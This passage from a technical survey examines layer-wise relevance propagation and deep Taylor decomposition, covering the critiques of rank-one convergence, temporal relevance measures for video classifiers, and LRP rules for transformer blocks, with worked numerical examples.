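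A large positive bias breaks the derivation. If this unit had a bias of 2, it would still be active when $a_1$ is zero, and the search would find no root. Trained networks often have such biases. Montavon and colleagues treated positive biases in CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two convolutional image classifiers, as additional neurons that can absorb relevance.

### Other root points, other rules

The other rules come from searching in other directions. If the search for neuron $j$'s root moves along a direction $v^{(j)}$, the same calculation gives

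$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{v_i^{(j)} w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'}^{(j)} w_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

When inputs can take any real value, the search can head straight for the nearest root. The direction is then the neuron's own weight vector, and the result is the **w-squared rule**:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j .$$

An input's own value no longer affects its share. For pixels with a known range, the search heads for the values in that range that activate the neuron least, which gives the bounded rule. Heading for the origin gives the basic rule. The first hidden unit then passes on its relevance of 2 as follows:

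| Rule | Root point | To $a_1$ | To $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-plus | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| W-squared | (1.5, 1.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Bounded, range 0 to 3 | (1.5, 1.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Basic | (0, 0) | 4 | −2 |

All of these root points lie on the line $a_1 = a_2$, where the unit switches off. The root point $(s, s)$ gives $4 - 2s$ to the first input and $2s - 2$ to the second. These always add up to 2, but changing $s$ can produce any split. With $s = 2$, all the relevance goes to $a_2$, the input that reduces the unit's output.

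Montavon and colleagues judge a rule by two properties: conservation, and positivity, which means that no input receives negative relevance. They call a map with both properties consistent, and they prove that the w-squared, z-plus and bounded rules produce consistent maps for networks with one hidden layer and no positive biases. However, requiring positivity means assuming that nothing in the image counts against the class, and this assumption fails in the example, where $a_2$ counts against the output.

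Consistency also doesn't determine a unique map. Montavon and colleagues point out that spreading the score evenly over all pixels and giving it all to the first pixel are both consistent. In the example, every $s$ from 1 to 2 yields a consistent split.

Z-plus doesn't choose the nearest root, although doing so would settle the matter. The nearest root to (2, 1) is (1.5, 1.5), which is a possible pair of ReLU activations. Z-plus uses (1, 1) because it searches only along a line segment that is certain to contain a root. Montavon and colleagues explain that finding the nearest root among the allowed inputs can be difficult.

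### The relevance model

The derivation started from a neuron whose relevance is its activation times a constant. That holds exactly just below an output that is a weighted sum. Further down, after z-plus has distributed the relevance $R_l$ of the layer above, neuron $k$ has the relevance

$$R_k = a_k c_k, \qquad c_k = \sum_l \frac{w_{kl}^+}{\sum_{k'} a_{k'} w_{k'l}^+}\, R_l .$$

The factor $c_k$ depends on activations, including $a_k$ itself, but Montavon and colleagues argue that this dependence is weak and treat $c_k$ as constant. This approximation, which they call the training-free relevance model, lets the recursion continue to the input without any fitting, provided every layer except the first uses z-plus.

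In the small network, the factor for $a_1$ falls from 2 at the actual input to 1 when $a_1$ has shrunk to 1 on the way to the root point used above. Each activation has less influence in a wide layer, but the argument that this is enough to treat the factor as constant remains qualitative. Checking conservation can't detect the error from this approximation, since the z-plus formula guarantees conservation whether or not the factor is constant.

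Montavon and colleagues also tried training a small network to predict each neuron's relevance from the activations below, then expanding that network instead. The maps were of similar quality on the digit task with two hidden layers, but this method conserved relevance only up to the prediction error.

### From Taylor's theorem to trust in the map

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, quote an overview by Holzinger and colleagues from the same year, according to which LRP's theoretical underpinning makes it "a trustworthy and robust explanation method". Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

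1. A first-order Taylor expansion is exact as long as the function is linear between the root point and the input.
2. The root points behind the rules satisfy this condition.
3. The expansion remains valid when one repeats it layer by layer.
4. The requirements on root points are strict enough to exclude misleading maps.

The first premise is true. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and the gradient is constant within each region, so a first-order expansion there is exact. At the border between regions, some neuron switches on or off and the gradient jumps, so an expansion around a point in another region can be wrong by any amount.

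Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer, which was meant to make root points easier to find, cannot enlarge the area where they may lie. At any layer, the admissible root points lie within the linear region of the network from that layer up to the class score. The training-free model does nothing to keep them there, because it chooses each root point using only one neuron's weights. It also assumes that the factor $c_k$ is approximately constant, which can be true only inside that region.

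They measured how often the root points stay inside the input's linear region. Their network had three layers of ten ReLU neurons, ten inputs, random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they computed the root points explicitly and compared the gradient there with the gradient at the input. Every rule they tested placed some root points outside the region. With the gamma rule at $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input. The share inside the region may be even smaller, because two separate regions can have the same gradient. The network's output should also change at a root point, but for 13.85% of root points it was exactly the same as at the original input, so those points cannot explain the output.

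The network was tiny and untrained. The result still refutes a general guarantee, but it doesn't measure the errors in a trained classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse, since the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

Suppose, then, that someone did enforce the condition. The simplest way would be to find one valid root point per region and use it for every input there. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the whole recursion then collapses into

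$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f_c(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. This is gradient times input, measured from $\tilde{x}$ instead of from zero. The reason is the chain rule. Each layer differentiates the relevance function of the layer above, and if the root points don't move, the only thing left to differentiate is the network itself. Deep Taylor decomposition aimed to be more stable than the gradient, and with fixed root points it loses that advantage.

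The root points of z-plus move because they are scaled-down copies of the current activations. A single neuron with one input shows why this matters. Its relevance function is $R(a) = w\,(a - \tilde{a}(a))$, where $\tilde{a}(a)$ is the root point, and the layer below uses the slope of this function, $w\,(1 - \tilde{a}'(a))$. The slope is zero if the root point moves as fast as the input, and $-2w$ if it moves three times as fast. The theory restricts where a root point may lie but not how fast it moves, so one can produce any slope and, layer by layer, any relevance map. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory could justify any explanation.

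The fourth premise therefore fails. This doesn't make the z-plus map wrong, and the derivation still shows how each rule treats its inputs. But it gives no reason to believe a z-plus map over a rival one, so the evidence for a rule has to come from tests. Sixt and Landgraf also note that no set of axioms singles out deep Taylor decomposition the way axioms single out Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

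### Positive-only rules and the loss of the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a problem with using a rule without negative shares in many layers in a row. Each layer multiplies the vector of relevances by a matrix whose entries are all zero or positive. After many such multiplications, the resulting pattern of relevances tends to depend very little on the starting vector.

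Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron sends 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 30% to the other. The explanation for class A starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and the one for class B starts with all of it on the second. One layer down, the relevances are (0.7, 0.3) for A and (0.3, 0.7) for B. After two layers they are (0.58, 0.42) and (0.42, 0.58). After five layers they are about (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), so the two maps are nearly the same.

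Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that if a sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a limit with no zero columns and no two columns at right angles, the product of the sequence converges to a rank-one matrix. Such a matrix turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The starting relevance can then change only the overall scale of the map, which usually disappears when the software adjusts the heatmap's colours.

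Real networks have finitely many layers, so they only approach this limit, at a rate that depends on the architecture. A convolution whose kernel covers a single position mixes channels but not positions, so convergence happens separately at each position. Overlapping kernels spread the convergence across the image, and fully connected layers converge fastest.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 ImageNet images, using VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional classifier with residual connections. They compared the map for the true class with the map for a random class, using a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The score was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for those that don't. In one example, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

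They also ran the randomisation test, which replaces the trained weights with random ones from the last layer downward. A map that explains the trained network should change as a result. The converging methods' maps stayed similar even after randomisation reached the convolutional layers.

Their third test varies the relevance at a high layer rather than the weights or the class. It replaces that relevance with each of two unrelated random vectors, propagates both down, and measures the cosine of the angle between the results, where 1 means the same direction. The cosine reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified backward passes they tried. Even on a network with only six layers, the median cosine for z-plus differed from 1 by less than a millionth.

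The w-squared and bounded deep Taylor rules have the same problem as z-plus. They also have no negative shares, so the theorem covers them too. The theorem does not cover the basic rule, because that rule's matrices contain negative entries. It also does not cover DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other.

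The alpha-beta rule is in between. It still converged with the common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$. With $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$, it converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and large values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also make the maps noisy. The theorem doesn't apply to the epsilon rule or to the gamma rule at moderate settings, because they also allow negative shares. However, the alpha-beta results show that negative shares alone don't prevent convergence.

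Mixing rules helps only partly. With the basic rule in the fully connected layers of VGG-16 and alpha-beta in the convolutions, the map did respond to randomisation, but mostly by becoming stronger or weaker in whole regions, while the detail within each region stayed the same. Sixt and Landgraf explain that if the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the upper layers can adjust the map only on an 8 × 8 grid. On ResNet-50, the mixture didn't prevent the convergence across the image, because the network's last convolutional layers have just 7 × 7 positions and a few overlapping kernels connect them all.

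Montavon and colleagues had earlier found that the maps for CaffeNet and GoogleNet looked much alike, and took this as a sign that the method works regardless of architecture. The results above suggest another possible explanation, which is that the maps depend mainly on the picture.

### The defenders' reply

Researchers who develop LRP answered in two ways. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built a test in which the correct explanation is known. A network receives a computer-generated scene with 3 to 10 simple objects and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The background carries no information, so a good map should concentrate on the sphere. The test used nearly 40,000 such questions, and the network answered 98.2% of them correctly.

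On average, 85% of the relevance in the best LRP variant's maps fell on the target object, compared with 71% for integrated gradients and 43% for gradient times input. That variant used z-plus in the hidden layers and the bounded rule at the pixels, the combination deep Taylor decomposition recommends. Using the epsilon rule in every layer did very poorly.

Arras and colleagues could not confirm that rank-one convergence harms the maps of their 12-layer network, and suggested that it may matter mainly in very deep networks. They also argued that similar maps for different classes are to be expected in an ordinary image classifier, because the network detects all the important features in an image whatever the class, and only the last layer weights them differently.

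The ground truth is the benchmark's strength, but the benchmark also has limits. Arras and colleagues chose the variant of each method that scored best on the benchmark itself. They also converted every map to non-negative numbers, so a method gets no credit for correctly identifying evidence against an answer.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment. They trained the same type of network to 93.5% accuracy on the standard version of the task, almost exactly what Arras and colleagues had reached, and z-plus again highlighted the right object. They then compared 1,000 maps and found that the highlighted object changed when they asked a different question about the same scene, but the map looked the same when they kept the question and explained a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another shape.

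The network's design explains both results. It attaches the question to every pair of positions in the scene before the fully connected layers. The question therefore changes the activations in those layers, and z-plus maps depend on the activations. The network determines the answer only in the top layers, and the backward pass loses that information. So the maps can score well on the benchmark without reflecting which answer they are meant to explain. Sixt and Landgraf argue that retraining the final layers for a different task would not change the z-plus maps. The convergence was also clearly visible at 12 layers, so it does not require extreme depth.

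The second reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), showed that the randomisation test gives noisy maps better scores. Two maps made of unrelated random numbers have a structural similarity near zero, so a method that produced only noise would pass with one of the best scores. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps to explain why gradient-based maps do well on this test.

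Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, the layers above can't either, whether their weights are trained or random, so the lake should stay irrelevant. Residual connections add to this effect because they carry information past the randomised weights. In ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated. In a test that covered parts of the image with a blurred copy, several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

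This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much randomisation changes their maps. It is a weaker answer to the rank-one result, which follows from the propagation matrices and needs no randomised weights. The argument about the lake explains why irrelevant regions stay irrelevant, but not why the relevant ones should keep the same proportions for every class. Success in a covering test doesn't show that a map depends on the class. Most ImageNet pictures show only one class of object, as Sixt and colleagues point out, so a map that always highlights that object will do well when someone covers it.

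### What carries over to transformers

All these experiments used convolutional networks or small ReLU networks. A transformer violates the derivation's assumptions almost everywhere. The inputs to its linear layers can be negative, and the biases can be positive. The MLP usually uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, such as queries and keys, and its softmax is nonlinear everywhere.

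The objection about linear regions therefore doesn't literally apply, because a smooth network has no borders between linear regions, but it faces a problem that is at least as bad. Sixt and Landgraf show that the higher-order terms, which vanish for ReLU networks, remain in transformers. Each further layer of the recursion differentiates these terms once more, so $n$ layers lead to derivatives of order $n$, and nobody knows how these derivatives behave. A first-order rule drops the higher-order terms. Some later rules for the softmax also come from a Taylor expansion, and they also depend on the expansion point.

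The choice of root point is even more open in a transformer than in a ReLU network. Zero activation is a natural reference in a ReLU network because it means the neuron detects nothing. A token's values after normalisation have no floor at zero, so no value obviously means that a feature is absent.

Rank-one convergence does not depend on ReLUs, because the theorem is about matrices. A z-plus rule for transformers could keep only the positive contributions, whatever the signs of the inputs and weights, so its matrices would also be non-negative. Attention rollout multiplies non-negative matrices too, and the same kind of effect makes its rows more alike with depth, as described earlier for a model of blood measurements.

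A transformer's MLP and joint attention have opposite effects on the convergence. The MLP mixes nothing across the clip, like a convolution with a single-position kernel, while joint attention mixes more in one step than any small kernel can. Residual connections should slow the convergence because they pass part of the relevance straight down, but they did not prevent it in ResNet-50.

Keeping some negative relevance does not guarantee that a rule avoids convergence, since alpha-beta keeps it and still converged in convolutional networks. Whether a particular rule converges in a transformer has to be measured. Binder and colleagues' criticism of randomisation tests applies with some force here, because every transformer block has residual connections and randomising one block leaves much of the signal intact. Two more informative tests are to keep the weights and explain a second class,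 or to propagate two random vectors down through the layers and compare the results. Neither test needs annotated clips or retraining, so anyone proposing a rule for a video transformer can run both.

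## Relevance in space and relevance in time

LRP explains a video classifier's output by assigning a relevance $R_{p,t}$ to every pixel $p$ in every frame $t$. The resulting map shows where in a frame the relevance lies. Users often also want to know which moment mattered, and whether the model recognised a movement or just the scene around it.

Spatial relevance compares regions within one frame, such as a racket and the court behind it. Frame-level relevance adds up a whole frame, and dividing by the total gives the frame's share:

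$$R_t = \sum_p R_{p,t}, \qquad P_t = \frac{R_t}{\sum_{t'} R_{t'}}.$$

Motion relevance is the part of the score that depends on change between frames. No sum over the map can recover it. Suppose a clip has two frames of one pixel each, with brightness $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, and the model computes

$$S = x_1 + x_2 + 2\max(0,\, x_2 - x_1) = 8.$$

Brightness contributes 4 to the score, and the increase in brightness contributes the other 4. The z-plus rule, which propagates relevance only through positive contributions, assigns 1 to the first frame and 7 to the second. Of that 7, 3 comes from the pixel's brightness and 4 from its increase in brightness, but the map shows only the total.

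If the first frame is replaced with a copy of the second, nothing moves, the score is 6, and each frame receives a relevance of 3. Conservation requires the relevance to add up to the score whether or not anything moves, so high relevance in a frame is not evidence that the model used motion. Between 2018 and 2022, three studies of convolutional video networks developed ways to measure relevance over time, all using some version of this repeated frame.

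### More relevance at the borders of the clip

In *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018) studied frame-level relevance in C3D, a network whose convolutions extend over time as well as space. C3D classifies 16-frame clips and was trained on Sports-1M, a set of about a million YouTube videos of 487 sports. They explained its predictions for 1,000 test videos, using the z-plus rule in the hidden layers and the bounded rule at the pixels. In a tumbling video, the map highlighted the hands, especially where they touched the trampoline, but not the trees in the background.

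Averaged over all the videos, the frames' shares of the relevance formed a U, which Anders and colleagues called the border effect. The parabola they fitted gives the first frame about 9% of the relevance and the middle frames about 4%, compared with an equal share of 6.25%. A straight line fitted to the same shares rises by about one percentage point from the first frame to the last, which they called the lookahead effect.

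The border effect could have come from the architecture, so the analysis was repeated on an untrained copy of the network. In that copy, the middle frames received more relevance because they have more connections to the output, so training had reversed the pattern. Squared gradients also gave a U-shaped curve, but the straight line fitted to them sloped the other way, so the evidence for the lookahead effect is weaker.

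To examine the lookahead effect, the study moved the 16-frame window through each video in steps of 8 frames. The slope was high at the first three positions and then stayed low. This fits the study's hypothesis that many videos open with a title screen and that the network had learned to ignore it.

One suspected cause of the border effect is that a short clip cuts off useful context. An experiment tested this by varying the spacing between frames, from one frame repeated 16 times to every 32nd frame. The effect was strong at small spacings and weakened as the clip covered more of the video. Taking every second frame also raised the network's top-5 accuracy about 1% above the baseline of 60%, without retraining. Accuracy fell again at wider spacings, even though the border effect was smaller there, so a weak border effect doesn't by itself indicate a better classifier.

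The repeated frame complicates their explanation. All 16 frames are identical, so any difference in their relevance must come from their positions. Missing context may have shaped the weights during training, but the zeros that C3D's convolutions add at both ends of the clip could also cause the difference, because they create an abrupt change there even when the frames are identical. The experiments don't separate these two possible causes.

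*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger position effect in VideoMamba, a state-space model that processes tokens in sequence and updates a running state instead of using attention. Using an LRP variant for state-space models, the study found that the first frame had the highest relevance in 67% of 300 Kinetics clips, compared with 6.2% expected by chance. VideoMamba scans each clip in both directions, and its class token comes right after the first frame in the backward scan, so the first frame's contribution has decayed the least when the scan reaches that token.

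They then ran the method on 40 clips of random noise. Relevance still declined from the first frame onward, with a correlation of −0.51 between position and relevance for the Kinetics model and −0.72 for the Something-Something model. Their own method estimates how much each token's contribution to the final state raises or lowers the class score, and corrects each frame's relevance for its position. With this method, 28% of the Kinetics clips peaked at the first frame. But the LRP variant still did better when they removed or restored whole frames of Something-Something clips, so a ranking of frames can be useful despite a strong position effect. The model itself may also depend more on some positions than on others. The noise test takes little compute, works on any video transformer, and provides a baseline for judging whether a peak in a real clip reflects its content.

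### Subtracting a frozen clip

Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, tried to isolate motion relevance. They used C3D again, fine-tuned to 75% accuracy on the action dataset UCF-101, with the alpha-beta rule in the convolutions and the bounded rule at the pixels. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Explain the original clip for the predicted class.
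2. Take one frame and repeat it until it fills a clip of the original length.
3. Explain the same class for this frozen clip, which gives the frame's spatial relevance. Do this for every frame.
4. Subtract each frame's spatial relevance from its original relevance, and treat the remainder as motion relevance.

In the two-frame example, the frozen clips give spatial relevances of 1 and 3. Subtracting them from 1 and 7 leaves 0 and 4, which is exactly the contribution of the increase in brightness.

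For a clip of a man doing pull-ups, the original map marked most of the scene as relevant, particularly edges. After subtraction, positive relevance remained on the man's head and torso, mostly at the top and bottom of the exercise, where the movement changes direction. Relevance on the metal frame and the video's watermark became negative. For a clip of a tennis serve, the remainder highlighted the ball and the player's upper body.

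These pictures are sensible, but the subtraction can also produce motion relevance where there is none. For example, a model might compute $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the brightness of the brightest frame, which does not depend on frame order. For a clip with the values 2 and 3, LRP assigns 0 to the first frame and 3 to the second. If tied frames share the relevance equally, freezing the frames gives 1 and 1.5, so the remainders are −1 and 1.5. The second frame appears to matter for its motion, but it matters only because it is brighter. The same problem can occur in C3D, whose pooling layers take maxima over neighbouring frames.

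Freezing can also change what the model predicts. For four frozen frames of the pull-up clip, the model predicted wall push-ups once, golf swing once, and clean and jerk twice. Step 3 then explains "pull-ups" for an input that the model classifies as something else, and the relevance adds up to a different score. This is one reason Hiley and colleagues described their method as an approximation.

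In a follow-up, *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020) gave three reasons to abandon the subtraction. It leaves negative relevance with no clear meaning, it relies on frozen clips unlike the model's training data, and it requires more computation as the number of frames grows. Their replacement needs only the original relevance map. A filter measures how sharply each pixel's relevance changes from frame to frame, and the method keeps the pixels where the change exceeds four standard deviations.

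They tested the filter on 1,010 UCF-101 videos and located motion with optical flow, which estimates how each pixel moves between frames. For deep Taylor decomposition, the filter raised the share of relevant pixels that were in motion from 27.8% to 41.1%. It kept only about 10% of the relevance, and they concluded that C3D relies mostly on static context.

That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. The filter detects changes in relevance, which can occur even when the model doesn't use motion. For example, if a model recognises a ball by its shape alone, the relevance still moves with the ball and passes the filter. Relevance may also stay constant, and so fail the filter, when a model detects a steady flow of water. Optical flow can't show whether the model uses motion either, because it only shows where things move. The 10% figure also depends on the chosen threshold.

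### Contrastive LRP

The third study builds on a variant of LRP designed to make maps depend more on the class. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found the same loss of class information described in the previous section. On three convolutional networks, the z-plus maps for a photograph's three most likely classes were almost identical, and a combined map for ten randomly chosen classes looked the same.

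Contrastive LRP subtracts what the maps have in common. It computes the usual map $R$ for the chosen class and a second map $\bar R$ for everything that is not that class, starting from the same score. Gu and colleagues propose two ways to build the opposite class: spread the score evenly over all the other classes, or reverse the signs of the weights that lead to the chosen class. The result is

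$$R^{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\; R - \bar R).$$

For example, if two neurons below the output have values 3 and 1 and weights 2 and −1, the score is 5. With z-plus, the usual map assigns all 5 to the first neuron, and the map with reversed weights assigns all 5 to the second. If each neuron then passes 70% of its relevance straight down and 30% across, the maps one layer lower are (3.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 3.5). Their difference is (2, −2), and setting the negative value to zero gives (2, 0).

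The contrast makes the heatmap depend on the class again, but the result no longer conserves relevance. If both maps conserve the same score, their difference sums to zero before clipping, and after clipping the total is 2 instead of 5. The contrast also can't restore information that the backward pass has lost. After five such layers, the remaining difference is only about 0.05, though a rescaled heatmap would look just as strong. In the version that spreads the score over other classes, the penalties from those classes can also cancel the relevance of a neuron that should have kept it. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives a small network in which this happens and the relevance ends up on the wrong input.

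### How far a prediction reaches in time

*Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models* (Fan, Kim et al., 2022) uses contrastive LRP to measure how many frames a prediction draws on. The convolutional networks it studies make a separate prediction at each frame and average them. For each frame $i$, the method propagates that frame's score for the correct class down to the pixels, using the version of contrastive LRP with reversed weights. The relevance is then summed within each frame $j$ to give the matrix entry $a_{ij}$, so row $i$ shows which frames the evidence for the prediction at frame $i$ comes from.

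They define the temporal range of frame $i$ as the length of the shortest unbroken run of frames that includes $i$ and holds at least 97.5% of the row's relevance:

$$r_i = \min_{l \le i \le r} \,(r - l + 1) \quad\text{such that}\quad \frac{\sum_{j=l}^{r} a_{ij}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij}} \ge 0.975.$$

If a prediction is for the fourth of eight consecutive frames, and the frames' relevance values are 0, 0.02, 0.18, 0.60, 0.18, 0.02, 0 and 0, the range is 4. A video's range is the average of its frames' ranges, weighted toward frames with higher scores.

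The main comparison used I3D, which convolves over space and time together, and TAM2D, which processes space and time in separate steps. The frames were evenly spaced over the whole video.

| Model and input | Range, Kinetics | Range, Something-Something | Accuracy, Kinetics | Accuracy, Something-Something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, 8 frames | 5.5 | 6.5 | 69.6% | 58.9% |
| TAM2D, 8 frames | 4.2 | 6.0 | 70.5% | 60.2% |
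| I3D, 16 frames | 6.6 | 8.2 | 72.5% | 62.2% |
| TAM2D, 16 frames | 4.9 | 7.3 | 73.1% | 63.0% |

The range was longer on Something-Something, where motion matters more for distinguishing the classes. But TAM2D was more accurate than I3D in every comparison despite its shorter range. Across 15 models trained on smaller versions of the two datasets, the correlation between range and accuracy was close to zero. Widening the temporal filters of a 16-frame TAM2D from 3 frames to 7 increased its range on Something-Something from 8.0 to 13.4, while its accuracy fell from 68.6% to 68.1%. The range seems to reflect a model's architecture more than its ability to use temporal information.

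Doubling the input from 8 frames to 16 added only about one frame to I3D's range on Kinetics, so each prediction drew on a smaller part of the video. Fan and colleagues suggest that averaging predictions makes a long range unnecessary, since together they already cover the video. When they retrained TAM2D to average fewer predictions, its range grew.

They checked the short temporal ranges without LRP. For each prediction, they kept a window of frames, then replaced all earlier frames with copies of the window's first frame and all later frames with copies of its last. Accuracy levelled off at windows of about 8 frames on Kinetics and 10 on Something-Something. This is good evidence that distant frames add little to each prediction.

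The range is a less clear indicator of whether a model uses motion. A model can have a long range just from collecting still images of a swimming pool across many frames, while one that detects motion by comparing two neighbouring frames has a short range. Action classes that people had judged to need temporal information did not have clearly longer ranges than classes judged recognisable without it.

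Fan and colleagues also mistakenly state that each row sums to the frame's score because LRP conserves relevance, but the contrastive version doesn't conserve it. The mistake doesn't affect the range, which uses only proportions. Their results with plain LRP support this, since the 16-frame ranges were only 0.3 to 0.7 frames shorter and Something-Something still had the longer ranges.

### What carries over to transformers

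Fan and colleagues left transformers out of their study. Frame-level relevance is still easy to compute for a transformer, by adding up the relevance of each frame's tokens. Elsharkawi and colleagues' soccer study and *STAA* (2024) compute relevance over time from a transformer's attention. With tubelets, the frames of one time step share a single relevance map, which *Emoception* copies to each frame. A filter that detects changes in relevance would then find edges only at the boundaries between successive tubelets, and these edges reflect the tokenisation as well as the clip.

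The frame-by-frame matrix is harder to transfer because it needs a prediction for each frame. A transformer that classifies from a class token makes only one prediction, which reduces the matrix to a single row giving each frame's share of the relevance. If a model instead averages its tokens and then applies a linear classifier, the score splits into one part per time step, and LRP could propagate each part separately. Even then, the range might be uninformative. Joint attention can draw on the entire clip in the first block, whereas a convolution reaches only a few frames at a time. Small amounts of relevance spread over every frame would push the range towards the full length of the clip, even if most of the evidence came from two frames.

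Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026) point out in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* that anything that moves also changes the frames. A feature that seems to encode leftward motion may therefore encode an object's position, which changes with the motion. They call this the coupling problem. To avoid it, they made 3,000 clips of a white ball on a grey background, in which the ball was equally likely to be anywhere on the screen in every frame. A feature that depends only on the ball's current position then has the same expected value at every moment, so on average it can't vary with speed or direction.

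Some features in three video transformers, including TimeSformer, varied with the motion, while none did in an image model used as a control. Video transformers can therefore encode motion, but this doesn't show that their class scores depend on it. When Li and colleagues erased the motion features, the effect on Something-Something classification was mixed and not generally larger than the effect of erasing static features.

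A more direct approach is to freeze part of the input and measure the score. Wang (2026), in *Kinematic Causal Attribution*, does this for videos made of 3D points, such as recordings from a depth camera. The method freezes one body region while the rest keeps moving, which changes the input less than freezing the entire clip. It also replaces the region with a single point that follows the same path, which removes the shape but keeps the motion. Let $S$ be the original score, $S_{\text{still}}$ the score with the region frozen, $S_{\text{point}}$ the score with the moving point, and $S_{\text{neither}}$ the score with a motionless point. The region's motion relevance is then

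$$M = \tfrac12\big[(S - S_{\text{still}}) + (S_{\text{point}} - S_{\text{neither}})\big].$$

This averages the effect of removing the motion while the shape is present and while it is absent. In trained models the two effects differ considerably, so no unique share of the score belongs to motion. Wang reports the difference alongside the average.

Wang tested the method on two tasks for which the correct explanation was known. One was to distinguish an arm moving at normal speed from the same arm at quarter speed, and the other was to distinguish a normal arm from a thickened one. With P4Transformer, a transformer for point-cloud video, motion accounted for 83% of the arm's importance in the speed task and 60% in the thickness task. With a convolutional network, the figures were 86% and 30%. The method thus detects the difference between the tasks, but 60% is high for a task defined only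 by shape. Wang attributes this to the transformer still responding to the frozen arm, because its fixed pose changes the body's configuration in the other frames. Training was also unreliable, and the transformer did better than chance on the speed task in only three of six runs.

Wang's method uses only the model's outputs, so it isn't a form of LRP and needs many forward passes for each clip. It could still be used to check LRP. If freezing a region barely changes the score, high relevance there probably doesn't come from the region's motion, unless other regions carry the same evidence.

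## Rules for a transformer block with the attention weights held fixed

The existing LRP rules cover the linear layers in a transformer block, but not the smooth activation function, the normalisation or the attention weights, which depend on the input. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proposed treating the attention weights and the scale of the normalisation as constants during the backward pass. This makes attention and normalisation linear, so the basic rule works for them too. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, where CP stands for conservative propagation.

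One alternative is gradient times input, which equals the basic rule in a ReLU network without biases. Its sum over a layer's inputs is the rate at which the class score grows when all those inputs grow by the same percentage. If doubling a layer's inputs doubles its outputs, the total relevance stays the same as it passes back through the layer. GELU, attention and layer normalisation do not scale this way, so the total can change.

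### Feed-forward layers and GELU

Each block ends with the MLP, so the backward pass reaches the MLP first. The epsilon rule works for both of the MLP's linear layers, though the biases absorb some relevance, as usual. The GELU between these layers multiplies its input $u$ by $\Phi(u)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than $u$. Large positive inputs pass almost unchanged and large negative inputs become almost zero, but an input of −1 gives −0.16.

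The ordinary gradient of a ReLU passes relevance on unchanged. The gradient of GELU multiplies it by

$$\frac{u\,\mathrm{GELU}'(u)}{\mathrm{GELU}(u)} = 1 + \frac{u\,\varphi(u)}{\Phi(u)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. This factor is 1.29 at $u = 1$ and −0.53 at $u = -1$, so evidence for a class can turn into evidence against it just by passing through the activation function.

The rule for GELU is to pass relevance through unchanged, since each output has only one input that could receive it. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that treating $\Phi(u)$ as a constant and computing gradient times input gives exactly this rule. They also note that early implementations, including the one by Ali and colleagues, applied LRP rules only in the attention part of the block and used the ordinary gradient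 for the activation function.

The choice of rule for the linear layers strongly affects how faithful the relevance map is in image transformers. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AttnLRP* on the transformer ViT-B/16 with ImageNet images. They removed parts of each image in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means a more faithful map. With the attention weights fixed, the epsilon rule scored 2.53 and the gamma rule 6.06, compared with 0.80 for gradient times input and 0.01 for a random map. They attribute the difference to noisy gradients, which they saw in vision transformers but not in language models, and add that $\gamma$ still needs careful tuning.

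The gamma rule strengthens positive weights, which doesn't suit these layers because their inputs can be negative. A better version strengthens the contributions that have the same sign as their sum. Strengthening the positive contributions instead can make the rule divide by zero. For example, if a neuron receives contributions of 1 and −1.5, their sum is −0.5, and increasing the positive one by half makes the sum zero. Increasing the negative one by half makes the sum 1 − 2.25 = −1.25. The shares are then −0.8 and 1.8, which are less extreme than the basic rule's −2 and 3.

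### The residual connection

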